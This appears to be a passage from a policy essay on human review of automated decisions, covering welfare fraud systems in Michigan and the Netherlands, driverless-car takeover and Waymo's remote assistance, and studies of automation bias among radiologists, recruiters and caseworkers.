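This suggests that review before action would have prevented many false accusations, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, 44% of 22,600 is almost 10,000 wrong findings. Fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy may be just an employer's typing mistake. A reviewer could have stopped such an accusation by asking whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone, but would have confirmed it if they checked only whether the figures differed.

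MiDAS differs from Robodebt because the legal test for fraud was sound, but the software replaced it with one that was much easier to meet. The 400% penalty was a separate problem. It was set by statute, so an official who wrongly confirmed an accusation would have imposed it too.

In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review and to reverse and refund certain findings. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue state agencies for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled that class action for $20 million in January 2023. The first people accused had waited more than nine years. By then, some of them had lost a job or a home because of the accusation, and refunding the penalty did not restore what they had lost.

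### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates, and settles the amount later. Acting first helps most families because they can pay the nursery on time. It became dangerous when the authority demanded the money back from parents who had already spent it.

A risk classification model helped select whom to investigate by scoring applications, and officials examined those with high scores. They could not see why a particular family had scored high. For several years, one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model therefore caused some of the unfair selection, but it did not determine how much a family had to repay.

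Officials were responsible for other parts of the affair. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to around 300 families who used the same childminding agency, without establishing that each family had done something wrong. Staff also demanded documents without explaining what was missing, and they labelled some parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which prevented those parents from repaying in affordable instalments.

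The debts were so large mainly because the authority read the law strictly. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. The parent should pay the remaining €2,000 but can prove only €1,500. The authority could reclaim all €10,000, whereas under a proportionate calculation she would keep five-sixths of the €11,500 actually paid, or about €9,583, and repay about €417.

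This process already included human review before action, and it did not prevent the harm. An official might have noticed that the demand was grossly unfair, but the authority treated it as legally required, and for years the highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the law allowed a proportionate calculation. Removing the model would have changed which families the authority investigated, but the all-or-nothing approach would still have ruined many of them.

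The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 parents. In 2025 many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. The tax authority could calculate from its own records how much benefit it had wrongly reclaimed, but working out what the debt had done to a parent's job, home or marriage required another long investigation.

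### Why appeals miss errors

An agency may take a low number of successful appeals as proof that its decisions are good. But an appeal reveals an error only if someone suspects it, brings a case and wins. If *a* is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, then

errors found by appeal = *N* × *e* × *a* × *s*.

If 10% of the people affected by the 2,000 errors appeal and 70% of them win, the agency finds 140 of the errors. It might then report an error rate of 0.14%, when the true rate is about fourteen times as high. These percentages are illustrative, but an agency that looks only at appeals can't work out what share of the people affected by its own errors appeal, or what share of those appeals succeed.

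People have many reasons not to appeal. Someone who receives a debt notice from the government may believe it, or pay a small debt because fighting it would cost more. Others are ill, have moved house or cannot find payslips from years ago. People who receive too much money rarely appeal, so errors in their favour are almost invisible.

Even successful appeals may not expose a faulty rule. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The claimants won, but the scheme continued for another two years. Dutch parents, by contrast, lost because the court accepted the authority's interpretation, so their cases looked like evidence that the decisions were correct.

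Courts can also trust automated systems too much. Between 2000 and 2014, 736 people who ran British post office branches were wrongly prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting because of faults in the Horizon accounting software. *Technology and Public Law* lists the scandal as an example of failed automation. Many of the accused were convicted, even though a criminal trial is a far more thorough review than any benefits agency can offer.

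In 2025, HMRC asked every affected claimant for evidence and learned that most of its Child Benefit suspensions were wrong. It would probably have found far fewer errors if it had waited for formal appeals.

### Sampling, delay and suspension

An agency can estimate its error rate without relying on appeals by checking a random sample of its decisions. If it rechecks 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%. At fifteen minutes each, the checks take 250 hours, a hundredth of the time needed to review every decision. In Michigan, even 50 randomly chosen findings would probably have included more than 40 errors if the first cases resembled the rest.

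Checking a sample of 1,000 decisions corrects only the 20 errors it finds. To correct others, the agency has to look for the causes of those errors and search for other cases with the same fault. If 15 of the 20 came from misread decimal points, the agency could recheck every bank statement the software had read the same way. The checkers also need to apply the law independently. If Robodebt's checkers had used income averaging themselves, they would have made the same mistake and reported very few errors.

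Delaying a decision's effect, as HMRC now does with Child Benefit, protects people before they contest it. An agency can also delay collecting a debt, usually at little cost. But delay alone would not have prevented the MiDAS accusations against people who never saw the questionnaire. The agency using MiDAS would also have needed to confirm that its messages arrived and to stop treating silence as an admission.

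With automatic suspension, an objection stops the decision from taking effect. Austria's new law goes further. The Social Democrat MP Muna Duzdar explained in parliament that objecting to a fully automated decision within two weeks cancels it, and a person then makes a new one. The authority must also label automated decisions so people know when they have this option. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, notes that the law covers both fixed rules and AI, and that a person previously had to approve every Austrian decision.

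This is a strong safeguard for someone who promptly objects to a wrong demand for money. It does less for someone who spends those two weeks in hospital. It also gives a new applicant little immediate help, because cancelling Lena's refusal would leave her with no decision and still no benefit.

Under the Austrian law, an authority can also cancel an automated decision on its own initiative within two months if it suspects an error. Süleyman Zorba, a Green MP, objected that this would make decisions less certain. People who have received a grant need to know whether they can spend it. A fairer law might allow more time for corrections that help the recipient than for those that harm her. Two months would have been far too short for Robodebt, which ran for four years before the government accepted that its method was unlawful.

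Under German law, an objection normally suspends an administrative decision, but public charges are an exception, so a household generally has to keep paying the broadcasting fee while it contests the notice. This is tolerable for a small monthly fee that the broadcaster can refund, but it would be much harder to defend for a debt of several thousand euros based on a disputed calculation.

### What would settle the question

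Whether later correction is enough depends largely on how many errors it fixes. If an agency makes 2,000 wrong decisions and appeals correct 7% of them, 1,860 remain. If reviewers stop 70% of the errors before they take effect and appeals correct 7% of the rest, 558 remain. To match that without prior review, the agency would have to correct about 72% of its errors afterwards. Appeals alone are unlikely to achieve this, but checking a sample of decisions and then searching for cases similar to the errors found might, especially where most errors have the same cause.

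An agency could test this approach by randomly assigning routine claims either to review before action or to immediate decisions with later correction. Independent assessors would check whether a sample of decisions from each group was lawful, including decisions nobody had complained about. They would record how many errors remained after six months, how long people waited, and what losses the agency had not compensated. Outside lawyers would need to examine the rule used to decide claims before the trial, because if it were unlawful, both groups would receive the same unlawful decisions.

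If correcting decisions afterwards left no more errors or lasting losses than reviewing them first, and most people got their money sooner, supporters of human approval would have little reason to insist on it for that kind of claim. But if most errors went uncorrected because people never objected, or if corrections regularly came after people had been evicted, the agency should delay the decision's effect or have an official examine it first.

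## Whether there is time to review: driverless vehicles

A car travelling at 35 mph covers 78 metres in five seconds, so anyone who wants to correct its driving has very little time, whereas HMRC can give a family a month to answer a letter. To keep a person involved, some companies have tried putting a driver behind the wheel to take over when the software fails, and others have tried having remote staff respond to the software's requests for guidance.

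### How long a driver takes to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's alert until the driver brakes or steers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers tended to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or other device.

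Some drivers take much longer than average to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Half of them needed more than about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if they had been busy with another task. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, enough for the car to travel half a mile. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but a carmaker that relies on the driver has to allow for the slow ones.

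These experiments also assume that the car gives a signal. If it doesn't recognise the danger, the driver has to notice it unaided.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

An Uber test car with an operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

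| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other" and not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified it as unknown and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path, but held back emergency braking |
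| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |

The software detected the object more than five seconds before the collision, but each time it reclassified the object, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore could not calculate that the object was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

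The delay at 1.2 seconds came from a feature called "action suppression", which held back emergency braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber had added it to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and for such cases Uber's design called for a gentle slowdown and an alarm rather than maximum braking. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph instead of 39.

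Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. She looked up from her phone about a second before the impact. The alarm sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, and the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked after it. According to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, the investigators found an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg. The average takeover time falls within that range, so an operator watching the road would have had a good chance of avoiding her.

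The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The company told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the radar had detected Herzberg by then. If it is right, better software would have given the car more time than even a fully attentive operator had.

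### Asking someone far away

Many newer driverless vehicles have nobody at the wheel and use *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the vehicle drives itself. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they do this. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how it works for Aurora's driverless trucks. Staff can make suggestions but cannot steer or brake, and if nobody responds, the truck is meant to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

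Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, explained in its letter of 17 February that when its software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent trained for that kind of question. The car keeps driving while the software continues to work on the problem. The agent looks at the scene and answers, on average within "a matter of seconds" of the request. The software then checks the answer against its sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route.

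Waymo's remote agents may confirm that a cabin is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. They do not watch the cars between requests, and Waymo never asks them to prevent a collision. This is sensible, because even people already sitting in the car can take too long to take over. The car has to prevent the collision itself, using braking and distance rules like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

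Remote assistance of this kind is neither human in the loop nor human on the loop, because most of the car's decisions need no approval and the agent isn't watching. Waymo reports that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Motional and May Mobility come closer to having a human in the loop for some decisions. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and proposes a plan, which an agent approves or replaces. May Mobility's agents approve choices outside the car's usual permitted behaviour. In both cases the car can still refuse to carry out the plan.

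Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive a stuck robotaxi themselves, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote its letter.

### What seventy people can cover

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than 4 million miles a week. Together, the agents have about 42.3 million seconds of attention to give each week (70 × 168 × 3,600), or about 10.6 seconds per mile. If a request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, they can handle one request for every 2.8 miles driven.

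There is one agent for about 43 vehicles, so agents cannot watch every vehicle continuously. The arrangement works only if the software detects when it needs help, and it also depends on how fast requests for help grow. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. If the fleet grew to 20,000 vehicles with the same mileage each and the same 70 agents, agents would have about 1.6 seconds per mile. Keeping the present ratio of agents to vehicles would take about 467 agents.

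*Latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, gets more attention than it probably deserves here. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 35 mph, a car moves about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. If the complete answer takes five seconds, the car moves 78 metres. Most of that delay comes from assigning the request and waiting for a person to read the scene and reply, so moving every agent to the United States would shorten it only slightly.

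### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the company had programmed them to sometimes ask an agent for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and directed the cars to pull over.

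The capacity condition has to hold from minute to minute, not just on average. On average there should have been plenty of staff. Even if the cars had sent a request at all 7,000 signals and each had taken a minute to answer, the work would have come to about 117 hours, while seventy agents working around the clock supply 1,680 hours a day.

Suppose 300 cars are driving around a city and 20 agents are available to help them, at one minute per request. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so five arrive per minute and occupy about five agents. One car's difficulty is unrelated to another's. If the requests arrive at random, more than 20 will come in the same minute only about once in twenty years.

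In a blackout, every car has the same difficulty. If each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, 30 requests arrive per minute, but the agents can answer only 20. A queue grows until a third of the cars are standing still. The 200 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which the agents can just handle, and each request takes five minutes from start to finish. To prevent the queue, the company would need at least ten more agents, who would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

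The real queue may have been worse, because stopped cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, describes images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggests that staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also wrote at the time that the jams might have happened because the cars lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the capacity explanation but doesn't rule out the others as contributing causes.

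Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, so it is now cutting back reviews that no longer suit the size of its fleet. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without them, but Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

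Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a different safeguard in its letter to Senator Markey. It said that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This is similar to HMRC's limit of 50 new cases a week, but HMRC can delay a case, while Zoox still has to get the cars already on the road somewhere safe.

### The school bus in Austin

The agents' next widely reported failure was not caused by a lack of time. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. State law requires other drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

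An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

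The car had stopped in a good place to wait and an agent was available, but the agent gave it the wrong answer. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the car had behaved correctly until a person's mistake changed what it did.

Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe advice, but this did not help in Austin either. The software can reject a suggestion to drive into a cyclist if the sensors show the cyclist clearly, but it is least able to check an agent's advice on the points where it needs help. In Austin, it requested help with the signals, presumably because it could not interpret them reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

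Waymo could let one agent keep a car waiting behind a school bus but require a second agent to agree before it moves. A car that waits wrongly holds up traffic for a minute or so, while one that sets off wrongly may hit a child. The second opinion would not be fully independent, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures.

### What the federal investigators have found so far

The Austin case followed a series of earlier incidents that had a different cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

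Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release from August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After stopping for a school bus, a car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. The report mentions no requests to agents. It lists 12 traffic citations between September and November, and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, before filing the recall in December.

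Austin's school district had asked Waymo to suspend its service during school bus hours, but Waymo refused. The company said it believed its software update was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The agent gave the wrong answer less than two months after the update was complete. Removing the software's tendency to drive on could not prevent that error, but Waymo could have programmed the car to stay stopped whenever it detected an extended stop arm.

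On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA will investigate what caused the later incidents. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

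The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The NTSB is still investigating separately and has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident.

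### Waymo's safety record and the missing figures

These incidents should be weighed against a good overall record. Waymo's letter reports 127 million fully autonomous miles with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. The figures are the company's own, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss, and it supports Waymo's decision not to involve agents in avoiding collisions. The record is much less informative about deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only a few fatal crashes over the same distance.

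Crash figures do not measure how well remote assistance works, because they leave out cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Austin's buses carry cameras that catch violations nobody would notice elsewhere. Waymo maintains that its cars did better than human drivers around buses. Either claim is consistent with the low rate of serious crashes.

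A good overall record is a reason to keep the cars running, but a company can still limit where they run while it fixes a known fault. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking data to keep its cars away from buses, or put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo has since accepted such limits for other faults. NHTSA (2026) reports that Waymo restricted operations in bad weather during a recall over cars that could drive into standing water. NHTSA also reports that, in another recall over closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix.

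*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Typical one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. No federal standard limits latency.

The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and accepts that nobody has found the equivalent limit for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second matters little if the car keeps control and checks each suggestion. Tesla's staff can drive the car remotely, so its missing delay figure is the more serious omission, although even at 10 mph a car travels only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

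The report also discusses whether the agent in the Austin case lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. The car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the case either.

The refusal to disclose intervention rates is the senator's strongest point. The number of requests is essential for working out how many agents a company needs when a city loses power. Waymo argues that the raw number is not material because the car resolves most requests itself, which is a fair objection to using the number to measure how autonomous the cars are.

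### When stopping is safe

The companies say that if advice is slow or missing, the car will stop somewhere safe. Engineers call this a *minimal risk condition*, which is roughly a safe waiting state for a vehicle. Smith has been pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as one, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane may create a new danger. In the usual classification of automated vehicles, a level 4 car must reach a safe condition without human help. Smith says that if Waymo's cars just pause in traffic where a human driver would not, they arguably belong at level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over.

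During the blackout, a single car waiting at a junction may have been quite safe, but a hundred cars doing the same could obstruct an ambulance. A parking space is a better place to wait than a lane, though a car in a jam may not be able to reach one.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and seriously injured her.

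Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but here it was safer for the car to stay where it was until somebody had looked underneath. The car took only a few seconds to pull over, so an agent who learned of the movement as it began could hardly have stopped it. An agent could have helped only if the software had needed permission before moving. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

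According to Waymo's letter, an alert is designed to reach an operator about 100 milliseconds after a suspected collision, but the car is designed to pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. Pulling over may well be best on a fast road, where another vehicle could hit a stationary car. On a city street with a pedestrian nearby, the same maneuver could repeat Cruise's mistake unless the car can tell that nobody is underneath, and the letter does not explain how the car would know this.

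A person's advice cannot help if a danger arises faster than the car can stop. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is investigating, among other things, whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time. Somebody has to make that decision about speed before the car sets out.

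### The data that would settle the question

The companies already have most of the relevant data. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Regulators would need figures for the busiest minutes as well as averages, including how long the slowest 1% of requests took and where the cars stood while they waited. Partial figures can be hard to interpret. Motional, for example, reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of interactions, readers can't tell whether its cars need less help.

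A simulated blackout could test whether the company has enough remote assistance capacity. The company would replay the requests from 20 December with its present fleet and staff, then with the fleet it plans to have. If the queue stayed short and no car had to wait in a live lane, supporters of remote assistance would have a good answer to critics on this point. If the queue grew as it did in San Francisco, the company would have to reduce requests, limit the number of cars or employ more agents.

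Accuracy needs a separate test. The car usually resolves a question before anyone replies, so the company could let agents finish answering a sample of these requests and check the car's answers and the agents' answers against the recordings. If the software were right more often than the agents on some type of question, asking them would do more harm than good unless the car could tell which answer to trust. The company should also report how often cars refused advice and how often they were right to refuse.

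Mixing recorded scenes in with agents' live requests could test how they handle rare but dangerous situations, such as encounters with school buses, much as X-ray screeners are tested with images of fictional threats. Waymo already uses playback of real events in training. If agents answered 3,000 such scenes without a mistake, their true error rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. At a minute each, the scenes would take 50 hours in total, less than an hour's work for the 70 agents on duty.

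## Whether reviewers notice errors and overrule them

The agent who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin had time to look, because the car was standing still. That single mistake is weak evidence of how often reviewers fail when they have time. Researchers have studied this with students, radiologists, bankers, child welfare staff and judges, and the results are mixed.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. The lowest requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next requires the person to detect errors and decide whether to override the system. The highest requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. A reviewer who catches many errors can still fall short of the highest level by overruling too many correct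 outputs.

### Following a machine that is wrong

The classic experiments on automation bias used simple cockpit simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave undergraduates a set of reliable instruments to monitor. Some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt them, students who had it responded to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

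Training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images with a correct suggestion and 20% of those with a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%. These were specialists doing their own job, which suggests the result matters outside the laboratory. However, a hospital would not tolerate a system that was wrong anywhere near 30% of the time.

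### Recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay generously. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

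The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make twelve choices, each between two applicants. One group decided alone, one had advice from a fair model, and one had advice from a generic model. The screen showed how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

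The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and professionals could override the fair model to act on such preferences.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the model's advice half the time, so 55% is far from blind obedience. This helps explain why the Commission has described the experiment in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored" the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed biased and fair advice equally often. These descriptions can both be true because the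 professionals gave the advice little weight, whether it was biased or fair.

The experiment is a better test of whether people resist discrimination than of whether they notice errors. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85% on the data used to develop them). A recruiter who noticed the bias therefore had a financial reason to go along with it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Real recruiters face the same conflict, and a clearer interface will not resolve it.

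### A fault in a child welfare score

Some of the best evidence that reviewers notice errors and overrule them comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", though staff can decline one with a supervisor's approval.

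For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs to the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff did not depart from the displayed score at random. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. Of the calls they received, the investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the rest.

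Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled wrongly. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels but also somewhat under 34% of the correct ones, which is modest error detection. Rejecting a correct label was not necessarily a mistake, though, because the score measures only one kind of risk and the office has a limited number of investigators.

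It is also unclear whether anyone noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who listened to the call, read the family's file and formed her own view would tend to agree with the correct score even if she never looked at the displayed one. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%, so they did not ignore it altogether. Workers' independent judgment protected many of the children concerned, but it did not expose the fault, which kept producing wrong scores until someone discovered it.

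De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the good results. Staff could still open the county's records, where the facts were correct. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the score existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the zeros, but it might equally have persuaded staff that they needn't open the file. The researchers could not separate these causes because they were studying an accident after it happened. If prior experience was the main cause, staff hired since 2016 may perform worse, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

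### Believing some advice more than other advice

Deference can also depend on whom the advice concerns. In two experiments on evaluating teachers, participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to accept a prediction from an algorithm than from an expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

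*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk score that Kentucky introduced to help reform bail. Judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew, and the total number of people released did not rise. The Allegheny data, by contrast, showed no sign that staff followed the tool in a way that worsened racial disparities. In Maryland, people made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too high but follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

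An average catch rate can hide differences between groups. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors that hurt one group and 50% of the errors that hurt another group of the same size, the agency can truthfully report an average of 70%.

### Overruling a machine that is right

Sweden's Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to recommend which job seekers should look for work on their own and which should join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers see the recommendation, interview the job seeker remotely and make the decision. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 of these decisions by 892 caseworkers, who departed from the recommendation 13% of the time.

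Judging those departures is difficult because nobody knows whether someone who joined a programme would have found work without it. Rambjer used the booking system, in which job seekers choose a time and the service assigns them a caseworker more or less at random, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. Suppose the algorithm would send everyone above a certain score to search alone, but some caseworkers send 80% of them and others 95%. Rambjer could plot the share who found work against the share sent, then extend the line to 100% to estimate what share would have found work if caseworkers had sent them all.

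The caseworkers did slightly worse than the algorithm. Among people they sent to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm's choices. Only a fifth of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. Job seekers who happened to get a caseworker who often overruled the algorithm were also less likely to be in work six months later. The algorithm itself was weak. It relied heavily on postcodes and classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with the 57% expected from random classification.

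Poor forecasting may not be the whole explanation. Caseworkers kept some people out of programmes on the recorded grounds that they would probably find work anyway, and these people did better than a random selection would have. Caseworkers also seem to have had other aims. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers offset this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. This lowered employment among the Swedish-born and left immigrants' employment unchanged. Someone who values equal treatment might still count some of these overrides as improvements.

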